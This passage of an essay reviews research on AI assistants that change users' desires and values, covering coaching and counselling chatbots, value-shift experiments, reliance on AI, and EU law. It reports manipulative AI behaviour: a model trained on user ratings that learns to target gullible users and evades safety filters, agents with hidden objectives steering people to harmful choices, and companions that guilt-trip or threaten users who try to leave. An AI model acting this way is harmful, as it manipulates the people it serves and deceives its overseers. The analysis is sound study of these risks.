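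It is less clear whether the changes last. A 2023 review by Schwenker and colleagues, cited in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), found that motivational interviewing did better than no intervention for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use. The advantage was clearest soon after the sessions and faded with longer follow-up. Most of the trials also didn't measure how faithfully the counsellors practised the method, so it is hard to know what worked. For coaching in general, Schimpf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials that found a moderate average benefit of 0.59 standard deviations. That figure combines performance, well-being and goal attainment, and it doesn't show how long the benefits lasted.

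Lasting change would be some evidence of ownership. If the smoker still doesn't want cigarettes a year after his last session, he isn't just trying to please the counsellor. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since a desire that someone else planted can last too.

### Whether AI systems can do it

In 2025, Jha and colleagues tested ten language models on counselling transcripts. At each turn, a model received the conversation so far and wrote the counsellor's next line. The researchers then scored these lines on a standard scale for motivational interviewing. Eight of the ten models showed at least fair competence on all four main measures. The researchers tried the best three on 34 real sessions that an addiction psychiatrist had held with patients in India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of them, and the psychiatrist on seven. In a separate test on sessions written for the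 study, two other psychiatrists guessed whether a human or a model had written the counsellor's lines. They were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by always answering "AI".

This was a test of technique. Whatever a model wrote, the next reply was the one the patient had given to the psychiatrist. The models might have done better or worse with patients who could answer them.

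Some of what earned the models high marks could also make a change less the person's own. A simple reflection repeats what someone said, and a complex one adds a guess at what they meant. In the real sessions, about 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. A good guess can help someone see what they have been trying to say. But if a man mentions that his father died of lung disease, and the model replies that he is afraid of leaving his own daughter the same way, he may accept this because it sounds right. The models' turns were also much longer, with a median of 27 to 46 words compared with the psychiatrist's seven.

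### Intentions after a ten-minute chat

Bak and colleagues did let people reply to the AI. They built CounselLLM by giving an open model, Llama 3, a counsellor's persona, background knowledge about motivational interviewing and diet, and examples from real counselling sessions. They recruited 26 adults who intended to eat better within six months but not within the next 30 days. Each participant had one chat of about ten minutes with CounselLLM and another with the unmodified model. Before and after each chat, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately.

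Intentions rose after both chats, but more after CounselLLM. Participants' knowledge of healthy eating didn't change measurably, nor did their beliefs about the risks of a bad diet or the benefits of a good one. So their intentions probably didn't rise because they had learned something new. It seems more likely that they gave more weight to reasons they already had, or felt more ready to act on them.

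One participant said CounselLLM had asked how a sugar addiction fitted "the kind of person I wanted to be". The participant found the question uncomfortable but said it made the problem seem more serious. Frankfurt would have little reason to object to the question, since it asks someone to compare a desire with the desires they would like to have. But it pushes the person toward giving up the desire, and nobody seems to have asked whether there might also be value in being someone who enjoys cake.

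In the last third of the CounselLLM chats, participants made 19 statements of commitment and no longer argued against changing. With the unmodified model, participants still made 20 statements against changing at that stage. With CounselLLM, they may have resolved their doubts, or they may have stopped mentioning them to a chatbot that kept praising them for wanting to change. A single rating straight after the chat can't distinguish between these explanations, and the study didn't follow up on what people ate.

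### Exercise with a chatbot coach

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested their exercise app, which includes a chatbot called Beebo that uses motivational interviewing to help people plan their week. They randomly assigned 54 adults to the full app or to a version without a language model, and measured what they did over four weeks. The simpler version kept the planning tools, the reminders, and a picture of a garden that grows as people complete their exercise.

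Both groups became much more active. On average, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the share who did the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled from 36% to 72%. The chatbot group did no better than the other group, though the study was too small to detect a modest difference. Most participants in both groups credited their weekly plans, the notifications and the garden with keeping them going.

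The chatbot may have changed people's attitudes more than their behaviour. Participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale in the chatbot group and by 0.8 in the other group. Their enjoyment of exercise rose by 0.3 in the chatbot group and by 0.2 in the other. Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on these answers, so the differences could be due to chance.

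In interviews, several people described a feeling of control. One said that the app "put you in control" while also "holding your hand along the way". Another complained that it accepted whatever they proposed and never pushed them to do more, the way a good trainer would. Jörke and colleagues were concerned that Beebo steered the conversation because they had scripted its topics, and that many users drifted into one-word replies. Someone who answers "yes" to five suggestions may get a plan that suits them well while doing very little to make it.

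### Progress without more ownership

Schimpf and colleagues measured felt ownership directly. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to set three goals for the coming month in one of three ways. Some talked to Leon, an AI career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Others answered written questions on much the same topics, and the rest had no help. The analysis covers the 323 people who completed the study and passed its attention checks.

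Two weeks later, people rated their progress at 3.45 out of 7 on average if they had talked to Leon, 3.34 if they had answered the written questions and 3.02 if they had received no help. Only the difference between Leon and no help was statistically significant. Self-concordance, or how much people felt the goals were their own, was about the same in all three groups. This may be because everyone had chosen their own goals, which left little room for improvement.

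Talking to Leon did make people feel more accountable, that is, they expected to have to answer to the system for their progress. People who felt more accountable at the start also made more progress, whereas self-concordance didn't predict progress. This could count against the idea that coaching works by helping people find goals they really believe in. Having to answer to a coach is a form of outside pressure, and at the two-week follow-up, people who felt more accountable had slightly lower self-concordance (r = −0.15). This weak correlation doesn't show that accountability reduced anyone's sense of ownership.

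People can also ask for pressure, as the dieter did when he told his assistant to refuse him fast food. If he feels answerable to the assistant a week later, that is partly because he asked for the pressure.

The researchers had told Leon to help with career goals but not to force them on people who cared more about something else. About 40% of the goals people set with Leon were unrelated to their careers, compared with 13% in the group without help and 11% in the group with written questions. Leon's users who set at least one goal outside work had higher self-concordance than those who set none. Schimpf and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and the two sets of users may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a coach can help people own their goals by letting them choose goals outside its assigned topic.

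### The career-reflection trial

A trial by Serena Soh and colleagues had results less favourable to AI coaching. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports those results and analyses the trial's conversations. The trial ran twice in 2025, first with 165 students and then with 277 young adults from across the United States, 224 of whom completed it. The researchers randomly assigned people to reflect on their careers either by talking to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or by writing answers in an online form.

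Both groups did the same four activities on four successive days. They identified a career goal, chose an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. The main difference was that only one group received replies. The questions were nearly identical, and the two groups wrote roughly the same amount.

Daily surveys suggested that the programme helped in both formats. But at the end of the second study, the agent's users were less settled than the people who had written alone. The table shows the differences, all of them small, as standardised coefficients, where 0 means no difference between the groups.

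| Outcome | Agent compared with journaling |
|---|---|
| Exploration in depth | −.08 |
| Identification with one's commitments | −.07 |
| Making career commitments | −.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −.05 |
| Career doubt | +.04 |
| Career flexibility | +.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −.08 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers, one month later | +.13 |

Soh and colleagues' suggested explanation, based on self-determination theory, is that people who write alone may feel more ownership of their reflections than people who respond to an agent. The trial couldn't test this because it measured outcomes but not what happened in the conversations.

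### What the agent did

Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 turns in the conversations. Two people coded a sample by hand, and the researchers used those codes to select language models to label the rest.

The agent left the reflecting to the participants. It rarely answered a question for them, and they rarely copied its wording. *Reflective Agency*, a study of six AI journaling apps, warns that automating too much of the reflection can erode people's agency. That can't easily explain why participants in this trial ended up less committed, since they did their own reflecting.

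In the second study, the researchers instructed the agent not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. It praised participants in 52% of its turns, or about a third not counting brief openers such as "Great". It praised them about as often when they described a problem or typed a few words as when they explored their options. The agent challenged participants in 1.2% of its turns, and it never challenged 55% of them. In the first study, whose instructions didn't mention challenging anyone, the rate was 1.1%. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but researchers would have to check their conversations to find out.

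The agent also pressed people to decide, as its script required. In the second study, it asked each participant to settle on something about ten times over the four days. Nearly half of these requests included praise, often for one of the options. In one exchange, it asked whether a participant would rather reach out for advice or apply widely for jobs. The participant wanted to do both. The agent said that made sense, then asked which they would realistically try first. The participant said it would probably be reaching out, maybe next week.

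When the agent asked for a decision, about 15% of the answers weren't decisions, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than others (3.8 on a five-point certainty scale, compared with about 4.3). The online form had presented each decision once and accepted any answer.

### Why the link with doubt is uncertain

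Participants who received more requests to decide ended the programme with more doubts about their careers. Among the 107 people with complete data in the second study, those whose number of requests was one standard deviation above average had about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt, after adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt. Nepal and colleagues ran 32 tests of this kind, and only this result remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The amount of praise people received made no detectable difference.

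The results don't establish that the pressure caused the doubt, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the agent or the form but didn't randomly assign the number of requests. Suppose one woman in the agent group is sure that she wants to be a nurse, and another is torn between nursing and teaching. The first answers each question once. The second hesitates, so the agent asks her again, and at the end she reports more doubt. She might have reported just as much if the agent hadn't asked again. Adjusting for participants' earlier doubts helps, but it can't account for indecision that first appeared during the programme.

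Other checks gave mixed results. The link remained when the researchers controlled for how long people spent talking and how much they wrote. It weakened by about half when they left out the planning day, which had the most requests. In the smaller first study, the link was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Nepal and colleagues call pressure the best-supported explanation in their data and hope that someone will test it with an experiment. An obvious design would compare an agent that accepts "I don't know" with one that asks again.

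In a typical session in the audit, the certainty of people's statements rose slightly, from 4.1 on their first turn to 4.3 on their last. Yet the same people finished the programme less committed than those who had written alone. If certainty at the end of a chat is a poor guide to how settled people are some days later, an intention measured straight after ten minutes with CounselLLM may not last either.

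### Less autonomous, or more open?

People can become less committed to a goal without becoming less autonomous. Friedman's obedient wife is fully committed, and so is a student who has always planned to be a doctor because her parents chose it for her. If a conversation makes the student less sure, she may be governing herself for the first time. People who talked to the agent reported more flexibility, and a month later they were exploring a broader range of careers. Someone who values the ability to revise one's aims, as Rawls did, could count this as a success.

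Two other results make that reading harder to accept. The agent's users scored lower on exploration in depth. If they had simply become more open, they should have explored at least as thoroughly as the others. They also identified less with their commitments, which was the trial's closest measure of feeling that a choice is one's own.

The audit also showed that the agent almost never raised objections, so good objections can't explain much of the difference. That would have been the most attractive explanation, because a person who becomes less certain after hearing a good objection has learned something. The agent's questions may have led some people to think of objections themselves, but one participant thought it would have been useful to consider other jobs, and said, "For this study I had to choose one direction."

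So the trial gives some evidence that talking to this agent slightly weakened people's sense of ownership, but much weaker evidence about autonomy in the philosophical sense. To judge that, we would need to know why particular people became less sure. The questionnaires would record the same amount of doubt whether the student became less sure because she had never liked hospitals or only because she got tired of the question. But in the first case her doubt rests on a reason of her own, and in the second it comes from how the agent behaved.

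Nepal and colleagues recommend that assistants ask for a decision only once, accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, and leave praise for an option out of any message that asks someone to choose. The evidence that repeated requests cause doubt is incomplete, but following this advice has little downside. If the man with the job offer says he can't decide between the job and his partner's wishes, the assistant can write down what he has said on both sides without asking him again to decide.

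## Whether people can tell that an assistant has changed what they value

Endorsement and consent protect people only if they can tell that an assistant has changed their desires. The smoker knows that his craving has gone and that an assistant helped him lose it. The man with the job offer may not know that his priorities have changed. If his partner asks whether he really wants to put his career first, he can sincerely say yes and believe that he has always wanted to.

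People can also notice a change without knowing its cause. The lonely woman knows she now prefers the chatbot to her friends, but she may think this is because her friends have become dull.

Frankfurt would say that the man's approval is enough, whatever produced it. Colburn and Buijsman and colleagues require more, but they consider only how a person would react on learning of the influence, or whether the person could learn of it. This gives little protection to someone who never learns of it, so it matters how often people notice in practice.

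### A neutral conversation and a brief shift

Rahman and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the sixth case. One of their dilemmas, adapted from a real Reddit post, is about someone who has been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but whose partner likes the city they live in. The researchers preregistered the study, which means they filed their plan in advance.

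Two hundred American adults wrote advice on three such dilemmas. After each one, they reported their own values by rating how well 19 descriptions of people fit them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Nobody had help from AI with the first or third. Before advising on the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text compiled from the same three models' output. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for any values.

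Seven of the descriptions measure personal focus (such as success and independence), and ten measure social focus (such as tradition and care for others). A person's score is their average rating for the first group minus their average for the second. Suppose a man averages 4.0 on the personal descriptions and 4.4 on the social ones, and so scores −0.4. If he averages 4.3 on both after a conversation, his score is 0, and he has moved 0.4 points towards personal focus.

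The real shifts were about this size. Compared with the people who read the fixed text, ChatGPT's users moved 0.43 points, Claude's 0.38 and Gemini's 0.31, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. By the third dilemma, later in the same session, the difference had almost disappeared.

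Rahman and colleagues asked people how good the assistant's answers were and how much they liked and trusted it, but not whether they had noticed a change in their priorities. Together, the seven measures explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities moved, which was not statistically significant. So a user can't conclude much about whether an assistant has affected his priorities from how much he trusts it. This doesn't show that people were unaware of the change, since someone could notice that success had come to matter more to him and still give the assistant top ratings.

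A person might miss this shift because nearly all of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the part of personal focus that includes achievement. Ratings for concern about others barely fell, so a participant who checked whether he had stopped caring about other people would have correctly found that he hadn't.

### The evening of the job offer

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at seven o'clock the man with the job offer gives his career a weight of 5 and his partner's wishes a weight of 6. By eight, his career has risen to 7 and his partner's wishes have stayed at 6. He cares about his partner as much as ever, and would say so, but he now favours the job. His career may be back at 5 by breakfast, but if he accepts the offer at half past eight, he will already have agreed to move to another city.

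Whether the new priority is his own depends partly on what produced it, and the experiment leaves several explanations open. The fixed text only restated points already in the dilemma, so the live models may have raised considerations that readers of the fixed text never saw. The people who talked to a model also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task, and may simply have thought more. Or the models may have emphasised opportunity more than relationships. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this last kind of explanation, but they favour it because earlier research found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich populations.

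New considerations or extra thought should trouble him less than lopsided emphasis, because he could more easily learn that they had changed his view and still stand by it. He can't learn from the experiment which of these happened, or whether he was affected at all. Its results are averages for people who were advising strangers, and he may be harder to move when his own relationship is at stake. But participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own assistant's messages than with messages from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. So he can reread his conversation and check whether the reasons he would now give his partner first appeared in his own messages or in the assistant's. A reason he got from the assistant may still be a good one, but he can then consider it as a suggestion instead of mistaking it for an old conviction.

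### Moral judgements two weeks later

Unlike Rahman and colleagues, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set out to change people's minds in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

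When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 people in the analysis, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts that people discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which could be mistaken for persuasion here, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

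The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. This evidence is indirect, because people can like a chatbot even when they notice it influencing them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* offers more direct evidence. It reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI system suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the views in the suggestions, and according to Scientific American, they tended not to notice that their thinking had changed.

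A difference in how the studies followed up may explain why the shift in values faded within half an hour while the shift in moral judgements lasted two weeks. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts each time, and someone who has heard a good excuse for the manager can remember it when the manager comes up again. Rahman and colleagues moved people on to a new dilemma before measuring their values again, so what the models had said about the previous one was no longer relevant.

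This is a problem for the man, because he will keep returning to the same dilemma with the same arguments in mind, so his new priority could last beyond the evening. Waiting until breakfast is still sensible, but if his career still comes first in the morning, that doesn't show it always did.

### Distorted values in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show how assistants can affect people who volunteer for a study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of similar effects in ordinary use, using AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025.

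They define an assistant as distorting someone's value judgements if it leads that person to make judgements that are not authentic to their own values. They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job, who begins to give titles or pay more weight than the creative fulfilment she cares about.

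A transcript seldom shows what a person really cares about, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, which they say arises when people hand their moral judgements to the assistant. They rated the potential as mild if a user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion on a question of values, moderate if the user regularly asked it to judge right and wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance". They rated the potential as mild in about 1 conversation in 70, moderate in 1 in 210 and severe in 1 in 2,100.

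In many of the moderate and severe conversations, Claude judged people in the user's life, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. A woman can knowingly ask "am I wrong?" forty times without realizing that she has begun to judge her boyfriend by standards that were never her own.

The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgement in the 1.5 million conversations. They found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They warn that the lack of clear cases of distortion is not reassuring, because their method detects distortion only if the user recognises it and tells Claude in the same conversation. It would miss a woman who has fully adopted Claude's view of her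 boyfriend.

These figures are rough. The main classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a severe conversation labelled moderate as agreement. The categories also leave out some of the influence that Rahman and colleagues measured. A conversation is rated as having no potential for distorting values if the assistant offers several perspectives and helps the user clarify his own values without imposing a judgement, which is almost exactly what Rahman and colleagues told their models to do. The man's conversation about the job offer would probably get this lowest rating, even if it changed which city he lives in.

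### Thumbs up, then regret

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs that a distorted value judgement or action had actually occurred got fewer than average.

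Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. That may be right, but the researchers didn't follow the same users over time. They also used expressions of regret to identify cases where distortion had occurred, and someone who has just written that they regret following Claude's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

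The ratings for false beliefs are more informative about whether people notice a change. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, still rated their conversations above average, as one would expect if they couldn't tell what had happened. The ratings for values give providers a reason not to treat users' satisfaction as evidence that an assistant hasn't changed their values.

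### Asking an oracle

People might know what they use an assistant for even if they can't see what a conversation did to them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Oracles*. They say that people treat an assistant as an oracle when they ask it to settle a subjective personal question. Asking "Does this text mean that she is upset?" treats it as an oracle, whereas asking "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" leaves the interpretation to the user. They sorted requests about such questions into eight roles for the assistant. In four, such as decision-maker, the assistant supplies the judgement, and in the other four, such as strategist, it helps people form their own.

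Fifty-two regular AI users in the United States said which roles they used AI for most, then uploaded their chat histories, which held 140,834 messages dating back as far as December 2022. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected if they had picked one of the eight roles at random. As a group, they ranked decision-maker fourth, but it was the most common role in their records. The role in which an assistant lays out different perspectives without deciding between them ranked second in their estimates and second to last in the records.

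The participants then saw charts of their use, with examples from their own messages. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another explained that they doubted themselves a lot and worried about saying the wrong thing. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on AI less in this way. But 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, and 7 wanted to use it more.

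Nobody checked whether the 19 kept to their intentions. The sample was also small and unusual, since people had to be willing to hand over years of private conversations. Still, each person's answers could be compared with a record, so this is better evidence that people were unaware of a change than a rating of how much they liked a chatbot would be.

It shows that people are unaware of their reliance, which is different from a change in their values. A man can ask an assistant to choose his dinner, gym and holidays for three years and still want the same things. But reliance gives the assistant more chances to influence him, and it may grow without his choosing it. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week experiment with 1,015 people and found that those who talked to a flattering chatbot treated it as an oracle increasingly often, while those who talked to a balanced one showed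 no significant increase.

### What these studies leave out

Rahman and colleagues measured people's priorities minutes after a conversation. Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on particular acts, Sharma and colleagues measured what people asked for and how the assistant replied, and Cheng and colleagues measured reliance. None of them measured whether people came to want different things for months or years, which is the issue in the lonely woman's case. The month-long companionship study by Kirk and colleagues came closer, because it found that people had become more inclined to seek an AI companion. The career-reflection trial also included a follow-up after a month, but it measured exploration and commitment more than what people wanted.

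In a better test, researchers would record what people want, give only some of them access to an assistant, and a year later ask everyone what they want now and what they remember wanting. They would then compare those memories with the record. If people misremember their old desires as being like their new ones, they cannot notice a gradual change by introspection.

People who can't name their most common use of an assistant probably can't reliably detect a slow change in their desires. But some changes leave evidence outside the mind. The lonely woman can compare how many evenings she spent with friends in March and in September. The man with the job offer has no similar record unless he wrote something down before he began.

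### Telling people afterwards

One possible remedy is to let the influence happen, tell people about it later, and ask whether they approve. Rahman and colleagues told participants at the end that the study was about shifts in values, but measured nothing after that.

Other experiments suggest that when people learn late that they were being influenced, their opinion of the influencer changes more than their opinion on the subject. In the experiments with slanted writing suggestions, researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterward. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people learned halfway through that a chatbot had been adapting to signals from their bodies. They then rated it as less persuasive, but their attitudes didn't change direction. The lower ratings could also reflect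 fatigue, because the disclosure always came at the halfway point. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that the share of people who kept the book they had chosen was only about five percentage points lower after they learned that a chatbot had been promoting certain titles.

Earlier disclosure seems to work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. With no disclosure, it moved their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100. A label identifying it as AI made no real difference, but seeing its persuasive aim and instructions beforehand halved the effect to 6.3 points. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, everyone eventually learned that an agent had been manipulating them, but those warned during the chat still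 thought less of its advice than those who found out only at the end.

A view that survives disclosure isn't necessarily a sign of failure. Someone may keep the promoted book because it looks good, and by Colburn's standard a desire that a person still holds after learning its explanation may be independent. But people might also keep a new view because they have grown used to it or invented reasons for it. Telling these cases apart would require asking people why they still hold the view and comparing their reasons with those of people whom nobody had influenced.

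What the assistant discloses probably matters too. If it tells the man that conversations like his shift people's priorities by a third of a point on average, he can easily assume he is an exception. Cheng and colleagues showed people their own messages, and many were surprised and planned to change. The study had no comparison group that received only a general warning, so we can't tell whether seeing the messages made the difference. But a personal record does give people something to compare themselves with.

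Even the best disclosure afterward doesn't mean that the person consented to the change. If the lonely woman learns how the chatbot encouraged her attachment and decides to keep the attachment, she can still object to the method, as can the smoker whose assistant secretly reminded him of his father's death. The man can do more with the information if he gets it before he replies to the employer.

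## How commercial incentives and rules bear on assisted change

Before an assistant helps someone change a desire, it could disclose what its provider stands to gain. Suppose the smoker pays $10 a month for an app that helps him quit. The company earns $20 if he loses his craving in two months and $120 if it takes him a year. He may still be right to use the app, but he has some reason to wonder whether the company wants him to quit quickly.

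Suppose a student spends three hours a night in a companion app and feels guilty about it. He asks the companion to help him become content with spending even more time there. Like the smoker, he sincerely wants help. But if the company earns more from longer use, it profits from the change he is asking for.

People disagree about whether such a stake spoils help that the user wants. Frankfurt would presumably say that it doesn't, as long as the smoker and the student identify with their new desires. On the conduct view, a stake does no harm until it affects what the provider does. A more suspicious view is that a stake nearly always affects what the provider does, so users shouldn't accept the help without scrutiny. Much then depends on how easily a provider's interests influence an assistant's advice.

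### Training on users' approval

A company's commercial stake can influence its assistant even if nobody there tries to exploit users. Companies have a commercial reason to train models on users' ratings, because the ratings are free to collect and training on them can make a product more popular. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what behavior this kind of training could produce.

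Williams and colleagues started with a small version of Llama 3 that behaved safely in almost all of their test conversations. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated replies, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. In some conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as try smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could lead them to rate Llama's later replies more highly. Llama learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers admit that this setup was unrealistic.

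In other conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to find those users and encourage them, while giving the others proper advice. It recognized the 2% from background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

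This works because a model that encouraged everyone would please two users in 100 and annoy the other 98, while a model that can recognise the two can please them without annoying the rest. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. They also found that adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

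This early experiment shows what such training can do, but it used a small model and simulated users, so it isn't evidence of how today's assistants behave. It assumed that real people sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them. Later evidence supports this, since Claude's users did so in the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied. Training directly on such ratings would risk producing more of those replies.

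The smoker could be affected too, although no AI company profits from his cigarettes. In his irritable second week of quitting, he might give a thumbs up to a reply telling him that one cigarette won't matter. If the company trains on his rating, it could encourage replies that undermine the goal he asked for help with.

### Agents with hidden objectives

A provider can also instruct an assistant to promote something. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions with the help of one of three agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

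Each participant worked through three scenarios, each with an imaginary user's request and four options, one good and three harmful. In one financial scenario, the user wanted a fitness tracker. One harmful option looked like a scam, another cost more than the user's budget, and the third was cheap at first but required a subscription. In an emotional scenario about a conflict with a close friend, the good option was to deal with the problem, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

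The researchers told the neutral agent to serve the user's interests. They gave the manipulative agent a secret scoring rule. It earned 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The last agent had the same rule and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent and 41.5% with the agent that also had a list of tactics, compared with 12.8% with the neutral agent. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent. The paper gives the neutral agent's rate as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, but both are far below 60%. The list of tactics barely changed how often people switched, so a company wanting this effect might only need to tell a model what to promote.

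In the emotional scenarios, 86% of the manipulative agent's users found it helpful, as did 87% of the neutral agent's users. Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. That conclusion may be too strong, because they never asked participants directly whether they suspected a hidden motive. In the financial scenarios, 13% of the manipulative agent's users raised that suspicion without being asked, as did 29% of users whose agent had the list of tactics.

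Participants were choosing for an imaginary person and had nothing at stake, so the study doesn't show that anyone's own desires changed. The researchers also screened out people with reported health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to influence. A rule that rewards an agent for causing harm is also more extreme than a company's wish for longer conversations. Still, most participants found the advice helpful even though a purpose they couldn't see had shaped it. If the student likes his companion's advice, that is weak evidence of whose interests it serves.

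### Companions that resist goodbyes

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied commercial products in ordinary use. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

One woman decided to delete her AI companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another woman's companion would block her during arguments until she won it back. The arguments used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

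The most disturbing case was a companion that threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave. A user of the platform had created the character and based it on someone with a mental illness in a book, so the threat may have resulted more from that user's choices than from the company's. Companions didn't always discourage other relationships. When the woman who later deleted hers said she would like to go out and meet people, it told her that she should and that she would always have it.

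Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a relationship-based deceptive pattern when it exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they benefit the product instead of themselves. They say companies design companions to keep users. Their evidence shows what users encountered but not why the systems behaved that way.

The sample was also small and probably unusual. Participants chose which messages to share, some had already posted about their relationships online, and other people may have been too embarrassed to take part. The study doesn't establish how common these experiences are or whether they changed what people wanted. But it shows how a commercial stake can work against a user's settled decision. The companion gave the woman second thoughts after she had decided that she no longer needed it.

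### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act bans some AI manipulation. According to Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must be met for the ban to apply.

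The rule applies only when someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the company that supplies a system and a business that deploys it.

The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like the cinema's single-frame adverts for ice cream. A manipulative technique exploits people's biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. It can count even if people know about it, provided they can't resist it, so the woman who read about her chatbot's forty farewell messages would not lose protection by reading the article. The provider doesn't need to have intended the manipulation, but under the guidelines the ban doesn't apply if the result was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

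The technique must also aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect. This means weakening their ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Ordinary persuasion, including emotional appeals, is lawful if the system is open about what it is doing and gives accurate information.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it builds up, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

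The exercises the smoker agreed to are clearly lawful. The secret reminders of his father's death are a harder case, because they exploited his grief and changed his behaviour. But he smokes less as a result, so the ban probably doesn't apply unless his dread amounts to significant psychological harm. He might have a stronger claim under the EU's data protection law, which forbids companies from using personal data in unexpected or misleading ways.

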